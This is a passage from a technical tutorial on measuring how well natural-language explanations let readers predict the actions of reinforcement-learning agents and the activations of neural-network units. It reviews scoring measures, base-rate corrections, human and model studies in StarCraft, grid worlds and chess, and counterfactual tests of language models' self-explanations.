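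A robot arm's action is a list of continuous numbers, so there is no ready-made set of options for the reader to choose from. Gyevnar and Towers suggest offering a subset of the possible actions. The difficulty of the prediction then depends on which wrong options are included. If the arm moves 2 cm to the left, the reader can use almost any description to rule out "20 cm to the right", but almost none would let them rule out "2.5 cm to the left".

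### Accuracy, log-probability and lost value

For test moment $i$, let $a_i$ be the agent's action, $q_i(a)$ the reader's probability for action $a$, and $\hat{a}_i$ the action that the reader considers most likely. Accuracy is the simplest simulation score, the share of moments at which $\hat{a}_i = a_i$. Two other measures are useful:

$$\text{log score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln q_i(a_i)$$

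$$\text{value lost} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[Q(s_i, a_i) - Q(s_i, \hat{a}_i)\big]$$

$Q(s,a)$ is the expected future reward after taking action $a$ in state $s$. Many agents estimate it. In a simulator, the researcher can also measure it by making the agent take the action the reader chose and letting it continue from there.

Suppose the grid agent earns 1 for opening the door, minus 0.01 for each step it has taken. A reader with state descriptions makes four predictions:

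| Moment | Agent's action | Reader's first choice | Reader's probability for the agent's action | Its logarithm | Value lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key directly ahead | Pick up | Pick up | 0.90 | −0.11 | 0 |
| Junction, key in the north room | Turn right | Turn right | 0.70 | −0.36 | 0 |
| At the locked door without the key | Turn left | Turn right | 0.40 | −0.92 | 0 |
| Junction, key in the south room | Turn left | Turn right | 0.05 | −3.00 | 0.02 |

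The accuracy is 2/4, or 0.5. The log score is −1.09, compared with −1.61 for a reader who gives each of the five actions a probability of 0.2. The average value lost is 0.005.

Accuracy counts the two misses equally, although one is harmless and the other is serious. At the locked door, the agent has to turn round, which takes two turns in either direction, and the reader recognised this and split the probability between them. At the junction, the reader was confident about the wrong room, and this one item accounts for more than two thirds of the total log loss. Measured by lost value, the miss at the door counts for nothing. The miss at the junction counts for very little, because the agent needs only two extra turns to recover if it takes over again immediately. If the reader stayed in control, walked into the wrong room and had to come back, the mistake might add twelve steps, a loss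 of 0.12. Anyone reporting lost value should therefore specify who acts after the first prediction.

Accuracy is the easiest measure to explain, and it doesn't require human readers to think in probabilities. The log score uses the probability the reader gives the correct action, so it can detect improvements that accuracy misses. If a description raises that probability from 0.30 to 0.45 while a wrong action stays at 0.50, accuracy doesn't change but the log score improves. However, giving the correct action a probability of 0 even once makes the total score minus infinity, so the researcher should set a floor, such as 0.01, before the test. When the policy is random, the best possible average score is also below 0. For the 60/40 policy, it is −0.67.

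Lost value instead measures whether the reader can act as well as the agent. If the agent walks past the key it needs and the reader chooses "pick up", the reader's choice counts as a miss for accuracy, but the lost value is negative because the reader chose better. A capable reader can therefore do well on this measure with a useless description. Lost value makes most sense when the agent is so strong that departing from its choice is nearly always a mistake.

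*A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) lists user prediction among standard measures and defines the "hit rate" as the average of $|a_{\text{pred}} - a_{\text{RL}}|^2$. Despite the name, this measures error, so 0 is the best score. For unordered actions, the score also depends on how the programmer numbered them. If "turn left" is 0, "turn right" is 1 and "open" is 4, predicting "open" when the agent turns left gives an error sixteen times as large as predicting "turn right". The formula does suit continuous actions, such as a steering angle.

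### Several steps ahead

Agents often take hundreds or thousands of actions to reach a goal, and Gyevnar and Towers warn that explanations of single actions may reveal little about the larger plan. They suggest extending the test to the next $N$ actions. The reader can predict all of them at once, or can see each true action before predicting the next. With probabilities, the second version gives a score for the whole sequence:

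$$\ln q(a_t, \dots, a_{t+N-1} \mid d) = \sum_{j=0}^{N-1} \ln q(a_{t+j} \mid d, a_t, \dots, a_{t+j-1})$$

where $d$ is the description of the state at time $t$.

Predicting the whole sequence of actions is much harder than predicting only the next one. A reader who has an independent 90% chance of being right at each step gets all ten steps right only 35% of the time. Small timing errors also lower the score a lot. If the agent goes forward three times and then turns right, a reader who predicts the turn one step early gets two of the four actions wrong despite understanding the plan.

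For longer horizons, it is usually better to ask about an event, such as which room the grid agent will enter next. The researcher can check the answer against the recording, and the exact timing doesn't matter. Gyevnar and Towers also propose asking for the agent's overall goal. The researcher trains several policies on different reward functions, describes each goal in words, and asks the reader which policy the agent is following. In their example, a soldier in a small grid world might be protecting a villager, hunting skeletons or trying to die as soon as possible. The researcher chose the reward, so they know the answer if training succeeded. Sub-goals are harder to use because researchers have no agreed way to establish an agent's true sub-goal and may have to label the states by hand.

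### Imagined rollouts

A world model's rollout includes imagined actions as well as states. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* sets out the usual algorithm, which alternates between sampling an action from the policy and sampling the next latent state. An explainer can describe the states, and a reader can predict the actions from the descriptions.

The researcher has to choose whether to compare the reader's prediction with the world model's rollout or with the real episode. Suppose the key is in the south room, but the grid agent's world model produces a rollout in which the agent walks north and picks it up. A true description of that rollout leads the reader to predict "pick up" after a few steps, which matches the rollout but not the real episode. Comparing with the rollout tests the description, and comparing with the episode also tests the world model.

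Both sampling steps are random, so a second rollout from the same state may go differently, and the researcher needs to save the rollout that the explainer described. The tutorial also notes that one world model can generate rollouts under different policies. If the actions came from another policy, or from a list of candidate plans, predicting them correctly shows nothing about what this agent will do.

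### Early studies with people

The best-known human study of this type is the StarCraft II experiment by Madumal and colleagues. Their agent played a simplified version of the game with four actions, such as building supply depots or training marines, and nine state variables. The explanations came from a cause-and-effect graph that the researchers drew by hand. During training, the system learned equations for how strongly each action affected each variable. The system's explanation for why the agent built supply depots and not barracks was that more depots were more desirable, because the goal was to destroy more enemy units and buildings.

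The 120 participants, recruited online, were split evenly into four groups. One saw only video of the game. Another received explanations that named the variables an action was likely to increase. A third received short causal explanations, and the fourth received detailed ones. Participants watched five 15-second clips and could ask "why" and "why not" questions about each. They then watched eight new 10-second clips and chose the agent's next action from three descriptions, or answered "I don't know". A correct answer earned 2 points, "I don't know" earned 1 and a wrong answer earned 0.

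| Group | Mean score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Video only | 8.53 |
| Relevant variables | 8.97 |
| Detailed causal explanations | 10.20 |
| Short causal explanations | 10.90 |

People given short causal explanations scored higher than those given the video (p = 0.006) or the relevant variables (p = 0.034). Scores with the detailed version did not differ significantly from either. The gain of 2.4 points over video amounts to a little more than one extra correct prediction in eight. The means hardly moved when Madumal and colleagues gave "I don't know" no points, which implies that people almost never used it. The scores therefore correspond to about 53% correct predictions with video and 68% with short causal explanations. Answering "I don't know" every time would have scored 8, only slightly below the video group's mean. Scores were slightly lower on the four clips that showed new behaviour.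 The explanations had no significant effect on trust in the agent.

*Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) built on this method. In a preliminary study, people who explained the agent's behaviour in their own words mostly mentioned a future action that the current one made possible. The new explanations also included such an action, for example that the agent trains a marine so that it can attack. Ninety participants then saw three scenarios, each with a different type of explanation, and made four predictions in each.

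| Scenario | No explanation | Causal | Causal, with the future action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighting an enemy | 0.38 | 0.50–0.53 | 0.60 |
| Rescuing a lost unit | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| Building together with the agent | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.81 |

The numbers are proportions of correct answers. Naming the future action was significantly better than the plain causal explanation only in the building scenario. People in that scenario were asked "What would you do next?", so the largest effect in the study concerns how well they could help the agent rather than predict it. In the rescue scenario, people guessed correctly 62% of the time with no explanation.

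A grid-world experiment is closer to the running example. In *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2022) asked 81 people to predict whether an agent would go up or down around some coloured shapes to reach a green square. One type of shape was dangerous, but participants were not told which. The researchers rigged the first episode so that everyone's guess was wrong, and scored only the next two predictions. After each episode, participants saw the correct answer and, in three of the four groups, an explanation. In the group given explanations in sentences, such as one saying that the lower path passed dangerous blue obstacles, 86% got both predictions right. So did 67% of those shown average expected rewards, 63% of those shown a heat map of expected rewards and 55% of those shown only the correct answer. Someone guessing would get both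 right 25% of the time.

Only the difference between the sentences and no explanation was statistically significant, and each group had about twenty people. Participants could also answer both questions just by learning that blue shapes were dangerous, whether or not the explanation described the agent's policy well. The explanations came from separate networks trained alongside the agent, and the networks' combined values picked the same action as the agent only 72% of the time.

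In all three experiments, people learned from explanations of some moments and then predicted the agent's behaviour at other moments, for which they had no description. The scores therefore measure how well people learn the agent's policy from a set of explanations. A test of state descriptions instead gives the reader a new description for each prediction.

### Playing chess from a description

In *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language*, Cui, Ling and Ng (2026) gave readers a description of the current position's strategy and measured how well they could use it to play chess puzzles. The agent was Stockfish 16, a chess engine much stronger than any human player. Each puzzle starts from a given position and lasts a fixed number of moves, with the reader, called the solving player, moving first and last.

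Cui and colleagues gave a language model a tree of moves built from Stockfish's recommendations, without the engine's internal numbers. The tree contained only Stockfish's best move for each of the solving player's turns and the three best replies for each of the opponent's. The model received the tree as structured data and was asked for a short description that another player could follow. A typical description lists which piece to capture first and then how to answer each of the three replies. Naming the moves is appropriate here because the aim is to help someone play, but it would be leakage in a test of whether a description explains the engine's choices.

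The solving player saw the board, the description and the moves so far. At the end of the puzzle, Stockfish evaluated the position in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn, and a formula from the chess site Lichess turned the evaluation $cp$ into a probability of winning:

$$\text{player score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-0.00368\, cp}}$$

An equal position scores 0.50, a three-pawn advantage scores 0.75 and a five-pawn advantage 0.86. The gap between the player's score and the engine's is a form of lost value in which the reader chooses every move.

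#### Replies beyond the main line

A description may prepare the player for the opponent's best reply but leave them unprepared for the second best. To find such gaps, Cui and colleagues took the opponent's three best replies, according to Stockfish, after each move by the solving player and asked the player to answer each one. They then continued from the branch where the player's answer left them in the worst position, and repeated this until the puzzle ended. The final score is close to the player's worst result against sensible opposition, though the true worst case could be lower because the procedure leaves out most replies. The number of questions grows linearly with the length of the puzzle, whereas trying every possible reply would make it grow exponentially.

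The same idea applies to an agent with no opponent. A researcher can vary the environment instead, by moving the key or blocking a corridor, and see whether the reader, with the same description, still predicts what the agent would do.

#### Scores with model players

The main experiment used 100 Lichess puzzles and two OpenAI models as players: o3, a reasoning model from 2025, and gpt-oss-120b, which has downloadable weights and is much weaker at chess. Each score is an average over five runs. For the results in the table, o3 wrote all the descriptions.

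| What the player received | o3 as player | gpt-oss-120b as player |
|---|---|---|
| The board only | 0.622 | 0.195 |
| Concept keywords | 0.611 | 0.320 |
| Description written from the keywords | 0.648 | 0.475 |
| Description written from the tree | 0.813 | 0.580 |
| The same, revised after criticism | 0.851 | 0.654 |
| The tree itself | 0.851 | 0.602 |
| Stockfish's own moves, for comparison | 0.877 | 0.877 |

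Descriptions from the tree raised o3's score from 0.622 to 0.813 and gpt-oss-120b's from 0.195 to 0.580. Both gains are large compared with the standard deviations between runs, which were about 0.04. The descriptions lost some of the tree's content, but o3 recovered much of it by criticising its own text and rewriting it up to three times. When gpt-oss-120b wrote and revised the descriptions, revision lowered o3's score as a player from 0.795 to 0.678. A weak explainer apparently can't identify which parts of its description are wrong. In one puzzle, gpt-oss-120b's revised text was long and detailed but described a winning position for Black as lost.

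Descriptions are also compact. When the tree for one three-move puzzle included five opponent replies instead of one, it grew from 3 moves to 11, while o3's description only about doubled in length. With six replies, some trees no longer fit in o3's context window.

#### When the explainer adds its own knowledge

Lichess labels each chess puzzle with themes, such as "fork". Cui and colleagues gave o3 the board and these themes, but no moves from the engine, and asked for a description. The themes alone raised gpt-oss-120b's score from 0.195 to 0.320, and o3's description raised it to 0.475, so more than half of the description's gain came from what o3 did with the themes. Cui and colleagues read the descriptions and found that o3 had added concrete moves from its own knowledge of chess.

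Here the description made the reader's predictions much better, even though its author had never seen the engine's strategy. That is fine if the aim is to help people play chess, but if the aim is to find out what Stockfish computed, the extra 0.280 is misleading because it measures the explainer's skill at the task. The same thing could easily happen with a grid agent. An explainer that sees the board can work out where a sensible agent would go, write that down, and score well as long as the agent acts sensibly.

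The other combinations fit this account. With o3 as the player, the same descriptions raised the score by only 0.026, since o3 already had the knowledge they contained. When gpt-oss-120b wrote the keyword descriptions, o3's score fell to 0.519, below its score with no description. The explainers' knowledge was also unreliable. In one example, both models recommended capturing with Black's queen, although the only legal capture was with the king.

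#### A game that the reader plays badly

Cui and colleagues repeated the test on 50 positions from Xiangqi, or Chinese chess, which has much less English text about it online. Without help, o3 scored 0.083. Its score rose to 0.388 with descriptions based on the tree and to 0.453 with the tree itself, but perfect play would have scored 0.651. The tree listed the correct moves, so a player that looked them up should have come close to the maximum, as o3 nearly did in chess. Cui and colleagues suspect that o3 treated the tree as a hint and still relied partly on its own judgement. A good description can therefore score low because the reader doesn't follow it. Giving the reader the correct answers directly, as they did here, is an easy way to detect this.

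#### Thirty students

In the human study, 30 university students each played 30 puzzles from a children's book of chess tactics. They played ten with no description, ten with the book's solution and ten with a description that o3 wrote from the tree. The researchers rotated the conditions so that every puzzle appeared equally often in each. Stockfish's moves would score 0.722 on this set.

| Player | Opponent replies tested | No description | Book's solution | o3's description |
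|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 1 | 0.452 | 0.573 | 0.604 |
| Students | 3 | 0.437 | 0.531 | 0.513 |
| o3 | 1 | 0.480 | 0.646 | 0.722 |
| o3 | 3 | 0.387 | 0.588 | 0.619 |

Both types of description helped the students, but less than they helped o3, and the students still scored well below the engine. With one reply, o3 played perfectly from its own descriptions, but with three replies its score fell to 0.619. A researcher who had tested only the main line could have concluded that nothing was missing from the descriptions.

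With three replies, the students did slightly better with the book's solutions, while o3 did slightly better with its own descriptions. Cui and colleagues take this as a sign that people and language models benefit from different descriptions. The students' results are weak evidence for this, because the difference is only 0.018, with a standard deviation of about 0.12 in each condition, and it reverses when the test uses one reply. The interpretation is still plausible, since the book's solutions are short and give only the key idea, while o3's list every variation. The comparison by playing strength gives slightly stronger evidence. In the weakest group, scores rose from 0.396 to 0.494 with the book but only to 0.453 with o3's descriptions. Some of o3's descriptions also contained errors, such as calling a knight a pawn, and Cui and colleagues note that such errors can mislead a player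 into choosing the wrong move.

The scoring differed slightly from that in the main experiment because the researchers couldn't go back to a student with new positions. Students instead gave a move for every position that could arise if they played correctly, and scoring stopped at the first move on the branch being followed that differed from the engine's. The o3 scores in this table use the same rule, so they can be compared with the students' scores but not with those for the 100 puzzles.

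### Descriptions written from latents

None of these descriptions came from an agent's activations. Cui and colleagues described the output of a search. The StarCraft II explanations came from a hand-drawn causal graph, and the follow-up added a decision tree that imitated the policy. These explanations, like the search-and-rescue ones, can predict behaviour well without describing how the agent's own network produces it.

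Two systems come closer, but their creators scored the text in other ways. In *Inherently Explainable Reinforcement Learning in Natural Language*, Peng, Riedl and Ammanabrolu (2021) built an agent that plays text adventures. Its internal state includes a graph of facts, such as which objects are in the room. The system finds the facts that received the most weight when the agent chose an action and turns them into sentences with templates. Forty people compared these sentences with ones drawn from the game's text, and preferred the templated sentences for understandability, human-likeness and the confidence they gave in the agent's choice. Nobody had to predict an action, so the result shows that the sentences were plausible but not whether they were informative.

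Wu, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *From Foresight to Forethought*, translated latents directly into sentences. A robot arm's policy proposed movements for tasks such as picking up a cup, and a Dreamer-style world model predicted 64 future latent states for each proposal. The researchers passed a quarter of these states through a small adapter into a language model, which they had trained on hand-written accounts of what the robot did. The language model wrote sentences such as "the robot grasps the cup by the handle". For the cup task and a second task with a bag of chips, human judges found that 82% of the descriptions matched what happened, compared with 37% for a version that was given the planned movements but no latents.

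The same language model then read the descriptions of six candidate plans and chose one. The robot's success rate rose from 30% to 80% with the cup, from 20% to 70% with the bag, and from 10% to 70% on a task with a fork and a bowl. When the instructions changed, for example to say that the cup's handle was covered in oil, success stayed between 60% and 80%, while a classifier that judged the latents without any text dropped to between 0% and 20%. With only 20 trials per figure, the numbers are uncertain, but the descriptions clearly contained information that the reader could apply to a new question.

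This still falls short of a next-action test. The reader chose the robot's plan instead of predicting it, and one model served as both explainer and reader. The descriptions also covered the world model's latents, not the activations of the separate policy network that proposed the movements.

Some researchers train explainers on action prediction, but it is hard to find a published test in which a separate reader predicts the next action from sentences generated from a policy's own latents. Such a test could be built from existing parts. Wu and colleagues' adapter could turn the grid agent's $z_t$ at the junction into a sentence, and a different model could read that sentence and give a probability for each of the five actions. Until someone runs such experiments, the scores from StarCraft and chess are a guide to the method and its typical mistakes, but they provide little evidence of how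 well language can describe what a policy network represents.

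## Choosing test inputs and correcting for base rates

A reader's score depends partly on which frames or moments are in the test. Most units are inactive on most frames, and many agents do the same thing for long stretches, so a reader can score well even when the description contains almost no information. The base rate is how often an activation or action occurs in the test set. Researchers can correct for it by choosing a suitable measure or suitable test inputs, but some of the most popular choices make the problem worse.

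### A unit that is rarely active

Suppose a unit of the grid agent is active on 20 of 1,000 frames. A reader who always answers "inactive" is right on 980 frames, an accuracy of 98%. A second reader, who has the description "active when a key is visible", flags 40 frames as active and is right about 15. This reader misses 5 active frames and raises 25 false alarms, so their accuracy is 97%. The second reader has the lower accuracy even though they found three quarters of the active frames and the first reader found none.

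Four other measures are more useful. Recall is the share of active frames that the reader flags, and precision is the share of flagged frames that are active. F1 combines the two in a way that stays low if either is low. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of inactive frames that the reader correctly leaves unflagged. For the second reader,

$$\text{recall} = \frac{15}{20} = 0.75, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{15}{40} = 0.375$$

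$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.375 \times 0.75}{0.375 + 0.75} = 0.5, \qquad \text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{15}{20} + \frac{955}{980}\right) \approx 0.86$$

The reader who always answers "inactive" has an F1 of 0 and a balanced accuracy of 0.5, so both measures correctly rank the second reader higher. But the second reader looks much worse by F1 than by balanced accuracy. Most of the frames it flags are false alarms, which lowers its F1 to 0.5. They barely affect its balanced accuracy because 25 false alarms are only 2.6% of the 980 inactive frames.

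Researchers often test on equal numbers of active and inactive inputs, for example all 20 active frames and 20 random inactive ones. The same reader still flags 15 of the active frames, but a false-alarm rate of 2.6% now produces only about half a false alarm on average. Precision rises to 15/15.5, or about 0.97, and F1 rises to about 0.85, although neither the description nor the reader has changed. In general,

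$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

where $\pi$ is the base rate, $r$ is recall and $f$ is the false-alarm rate. For a sparse-autoencoder feature that is active in 0.01% of contexts, the same $r$ and $f$ give a precision of 0.003, so only about one flagged context in 340 would really activate the feature.

A researcher can correct the distortion by weighting. If 20 inactive frames represent 980, each false alarm should count 49 times. But the corrected estimate is very noisy. There is about a 60% chance that the 20 sampled frames include none of the 25 that cause false alarms, which makes the estimated precision 1. If they include one, the estimate is 15/(15 + 49), or 0.23. With 490 inactive frames, each false alarm counts twice and the researcher can expect about twelve of them, so the estimate is much steadier. When a unit is rarely active, most test frames should therefore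 be inactive.

### An agent that repeats itself

Actions have the same problem. Suppose an agent repeats its last action on 900 of 1,000 steps, as the grid agent might in a long corridor. Three readers predict the action at every step. The first always predicts that the agent will repeat its last action, and the other two read state descriptions from different explainers.

| Reader | Correct on 900 repeats | Correct on 100 changes | Accuracy on all steps |
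|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the last action | 900 | 0 | 90% |
| Explainer A's descriptions | 880 | 40 | 92% |
| Explainer B's descriptions | 900 | 20 | 92% |

Only the score on steps where the agent's action changes shows what the reader learned about the agent's decisions. On those steps, the reader predicts 40% of actions correctly with explainer A's descriptions, 20% with explainer B's, and none by copying the previous action. Over all steps, A's descriptions seem only two points better than copying and no better than B's.

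The researcher should still include repeats in the test. A reader who knows that every test item is a change can rule out the last action, and a reader who predicts a change at every step will do well on changes but badly on repeats. Mixing the two types without labelling them and reporting a separate score for each is safer. Explainer A scores 98% on repeats and 40% on changes.

The changes also have their own base rate. If the agent nearly always steps forward after a turn, a reader who always answered "step forward" might be right at 45 of the 100 changes, which would beat explainer A's 40%. A fairer minimum to beat is the score from guessing the action that most often follows the previous one, as counted in separate episodes.

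### Which measures notice a bad description

In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) checked 18 measures for scoring unit descriptions, most of them from earlier work. They treated each measure as a function of two lists, which record the unit's activation on every input and whether the described concept is present in that input. They then took the correct concept for a unit and damaged the second list in two ways.

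The missing labels test removes the concept label from a random half of the inputs that have it, which imitates a description that is too narrow. The extra labels test adds the label to random other inputs until twice as many have it, which imitates a description that is too broad. A sound measure's score should fall in both cases, and to pass, it had to fall by more than 0.001 for over 90% of units. Oikarinen and colleagues ran the tests on real units from image and language models, and on simulated units that matched their concept perfectly and were active on anything from half of the inputs to one in 10,000.

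Suppose "active when a key is visible" is exactly right for the unit with 20 active frames, so it scores 1 on every measure. A narrow version, "active when a yellow key is visible", covers 10 of the 20. A broad version, "active when a key or a ball is visible", covers all 20 active frames and 20 silent ones.

| Measure | Too narrow | Too broad | Passed both tests in 2025? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.99 | 0.98 | No, failed both |
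| Recall | 0.50 | 1.00 | No, failed extra labels |
| Precision | 1.00 | 0.50 | No, failed missing labels |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.75 | 0.99 | No, failed extra labels |
| F1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | Yes |
| Intersection over union | 0.50 | 0.50 | Yes |
| Pearson correlation | 0.70 | 0.70 | Yes |

Intersection over union is the number of active frames the description covers, divided by the number of frames that are active, covered or both. Two measures not in the table, cosine similarity and the area under the precision-recall curve, also passed. The latter summarises precision across all thresholds.

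Most of the failures occur because activations are rare. If a perfect description is broadened to cover twice as many frames, balanced accuracy falls by $\pi/(2(1-\pi))$, where $\pi$ is the fraction of frames on which the unit is active. The drop is 0.01 for a unit active on 2% of frames but 0.0005 for a unit active on one frame in 1,000. F1 falls by a third and intersection over union by half, however rare the activation.

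These results count against the two best-known ways of scoring unit descriptions. Detection scoring, as EleutherAI described it, is balanced accuracy, which is good at catching descriptions that are too narrow but poor at catching ones that are too broad. OpenAI used correlation, which passes on a random sample of inputs, but calculated it on a mix of top-activating and random excerpts. On that mix, extra labels lowered the correlation for only 60% of real units. An overly broad description correctly predicts the strongest activations, which make up half the test, and the random half rarely includes an input that it wrongly covers.

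The earlier *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) likewise reports significantly lower scores on random text alone than on the mixed sample. The autoencoder features still outscored the alternatives, so the mixed sample seems to have inflated the scores more than it changed the ranking.

Passing both tests is a minimum requirement, so Oikarinen and colleagues also tried the measures on units whose function they knew, such as the output neurons of a classifier. They scored every pairing of a unit with a description and checked whether the correct pairings scored highest. On a scale where 1 is perfect and random guessing is close to 0, correlation averaged 0.88, cosine similarity 0.87, F1 0.81, recall 0.67 and correlation on the mixed sample 0.66. The measures that passed the first two tests mostly did best here too, although the researchers acknowledge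 that output neurons may not be typical of hidden units.

Cosine similarity is affected by a unit's average activation, which is well away from zero in many recurrent units. Adding 1 to every activation in one image model reduced cosine similarity from 0.90 to 0.04, while the other measures didn't change. Correlation is therefore the safer choice for a graded unit. For a unit that is mostly off, F1 works well if the test set has the natural base rate or the researcher weights the results to match it. The researcher also has to choose the activation level that counts as "active", preferably using frames outside the test set.

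### Test sentences built from the description

A good measure can't help if the test never includes the inputs on which the description is wrong. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* illustrates this with a neuron that is active only on "2000" but has the description "years 2000 and 2001". OpenAI's test used five top-activating excerpts and five random ones. If one excerpt in 1,000 contains "2001", the chance that any of the five random excerpts does is

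$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^5 \approx 0.005$$

The description is wrong about half of what it covers, yet it can get a perfect score 99.5% of the time.

In the same work, the researchers tested 300 of the roughly 1,700 GPT-2 XL neurons whose descriptions had scored at least 0.8. For each description, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that it covered and put each one into a sentence. If the neuron didn't activate on those sentences, the description was too broad. They also searched a large body of text for words that activated the neuron, and counted the description as too narrow if GPT-3.5 judged that it didn't cover them. The researchers checked the sentences by hand, found over 95% valid and removed the rest.

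The descriptions had an average precision of 0.64, a recall of 0.50 and an F1 of 0.56. When the researchers paired the descriptions with random neurons, F1 was 0.00. The descriptions therefore contain information about their neurons, but far less than a reader would expect from a score of 0.8. For example, a neuron described as responding to days of the week fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia. Among these 300 neurons, F1 had a correlation of −0.1 with the original score, so a description that scored 0.9 was no more reliable than one that scored 0.8.

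Constructed sentences give "2000" and "2001" equal weight, however often each occurs in ordinary text. Equal weighting is right for finding what a description gets wrong, but it means this precision doesn't estimate how often a reader will be wrong in practice.

The researchers also used a linear classifier to combine the activations of several neurons. With 16 neurons that had similar descriptions, F1 rose to 0.73, but 16 random neurons reached 0.69. Anyone who fits a classifier on top of the units should also report the score for random units, because fitting alone can produce most of the score.

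#### Swapping activations

In the second half of the work, the researchers tested whether the described neurons affect what the model writes. In one task, GPT-2 XL completes a sentence about the capital of Canada. They replaced the activations of selected neurons with those from the same sentence about another country, then counted how often the model named the other country's capital. Other tasks involved numbers and verb tenses.

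The researchers selected neurons in three ways: at random, by how well a relevant description scored, or by how closely activation tracked the relevant words. On most tasks, selecting by description worked about as well as selecting at random. It worked better for numbers, but still much worse than selecting by activation. Neurons that carry these concepts evidently exist, but the descriptions were poor at identifying them. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons that tracked the words best accounted for 80% of the effect, but that 20% is still hundreds of neurons. The researchers found no task in which changing a single neuron changed the model's answer.

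#### Building test frames for an agent

For a grid agent, the researcher can list situations that the description covers, such as a key nearby, a key at the far edge and a key behind an open door, and build frames for each. The researcher finds the second half of the test inputs by searching recorded episodes for frames that activate the unit. For a recurrent unit, the researcher has to set up the situation early in an episode and let the agent play on, so that the unit has its usual history.

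Using only built frames creates a different error. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that researchers often treat every input from the ordinary data as free of the concept, although some contain it. In the simulator, the researcher can avoid this error by checking every recorded frame for a key.

### Counterfactual inputs

One next action provides limited evidence about a state description. A researcher can get more by changing the situation and asking the reader what the agent would do then. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* tested language models' explanations of their own answers this way, measuring a property its authors call counterfactual simulatability.

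In one example, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca, and explained that people there seldom eat pork. A reader would infer that pork belly is also hard to find there, but GPT-4 answered that it isn't. The explanation is reasonable and factually sound, but it leads the reader to predict GPT-4's second answer incorrectly.

The work uses two measures. Let $C^*$ be the set of changed inputs for which the reader can infer an answer from the explanation. For each input $x'$ in the set, $h(x')$ is the reader's inference and $o_{x'}$ is the model's actual output. With $\alpha$ as a measure of similarity between two inputs,

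$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{|C^*|}\sum_{x' \in C^*} \mathbf{1}[h(x') = o_{x'}], \qquad \text{generality} = 1 - \operatorname{average}_{x' \neq x''}\, \alpha(x', x'')$$

Precision here is the share of predictions that are correct, and does not depend on which frames are flagged. Generality measures how varied the inputs are to which the explanation applies. If a description of the grid agent applies to three layouts, and the three pairs of layouts share 90%, 80% and 70% of their tiles, the average overlap is 80% and the generality is 0.2.

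On yes-or-no factual questions, human readers correctly predicted 81% to 84% of GPT-4's answers and about 77% of GPT-3.5's. As a check, the researchers forced models to justify the answer they had rejected. Precision fell from 83% to 38%, so the test can detect bad explanations. Precision had almost no correlation with how plausible people found an explanation (0.01 to 0.02), although the raters' agreement with one another was about 0.38. Precision did not correlate with generality either.

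Readers could infer an answer for only about 59% of the changed factual questions, and precision excludes the rest. A cautious reader can therefore raise precision by skipping hard questions, so any report of the score should include the share skipped. The figures also don't show how often readers would have been right without the explanation, and random guessing would be right half the time.

#### How the choice of changes affects the result

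*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang et al., 2026) identifies three ways to choose bad counterfactuals, each with a close equivalent in a grid world. Changing only one thing at a time is too simple a test if the agent's decisions depend on combinations, such as the key's position and whether the door is open. Random edits can produce situations that never occur, such as a key inside a wall. And if the new situation is too different from the original, the reader has to guess what the description didn't cover.

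They solved this by taking the changed inputs from real data. For a question about a patient's risk of heart disease, the counterfactual was another patient in the dataset who differed in at most two features. They also made sure each set contained a mix of correct answers. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions, explanations raised the readers' accuracy by 4 to 11 percentage points, which is 11% to 37% of the possible improvement. But between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five readers to the wrong prediction. In one case, GPT-5.2 chose not to swerve a car and explained that it preferred not to take active measures, but it chose to swerve when the men and women in the scenario changed places.

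How much an explanation appears to help depends partly on the test questions. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, kept the explanations the same and varied how they built the follow-up questions. Explanations usually helped a weaker model reader most when the new question replaced a key term with a related one. For a stronger reader, changing a word such as "all" to "some" was among the changes that made explanations most helpful. Explanations could add little for the stronger reader on questions with extra background facts, because it already predicted 63% of the answers without one, compared with 41% for the weaker reader.

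Hong and Roth also measured how often a reader simply repeats the model's original answer, which is like copying an agent's last action. The same remedy should work, which is to include enough inputs on which the answer changes and score them separately.

Results from multiple-choice tasks may not carry over to open-ended behaviour. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports that two models' ordinary explanations did not improve the predictions of any of five model readers, and suggests that this may differ from Mayne and colleagues' result because the tasks were different. When a model can respond in countless ways, a correct prediction has to be defined differently. In *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025), the reader infers a set of possible outputs, and the prediction is correct if the actual output falls within it. Similarly, a reader could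 predict a range of movements for a robot arm. The range has to be narrow, because a reader who included every possible movement would always be right.

#### Moving the key

Counterfactuals can distinguish the second grid agent, which has no memory of the key and always takes the first doorway on its right, from the agent that remembers the key. Suppose the key is in the north room in 90 of 100 episodes, and a new description at each junction names the room where the key is. These descriptions are false as descriptions of the second agent's memory, but a reader who uses them predicts its turn correctly 90% of the time. If the researcher puts the key in each of the two rooms equally often, the score falls to 50%, which is chance level. The same descriptions would score 100% in both tests for the agent that remembers the key.

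The researcher has to move the key before the episode starts, because moving it once the agent is at the junction changes neither the observation nor the agent's memory, and both agents would carry on as before. A single description can also be used for several episodes. A reader who knows that the agent was "heading back for the key in the north room" can predict what it will do after seeing the key in the south room instead. The reader would most naturally predict a left turn, which is right for the first agent and wrong for the second.

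### Descriptions of untrained networks

Pairing a description with a random unit shows how well a wrong description scores. Another control tests whether a high score means the network learned something. The researcher replaces the network's weights with random ones, describes the units of this untrained network and scores the descriptions the same way.

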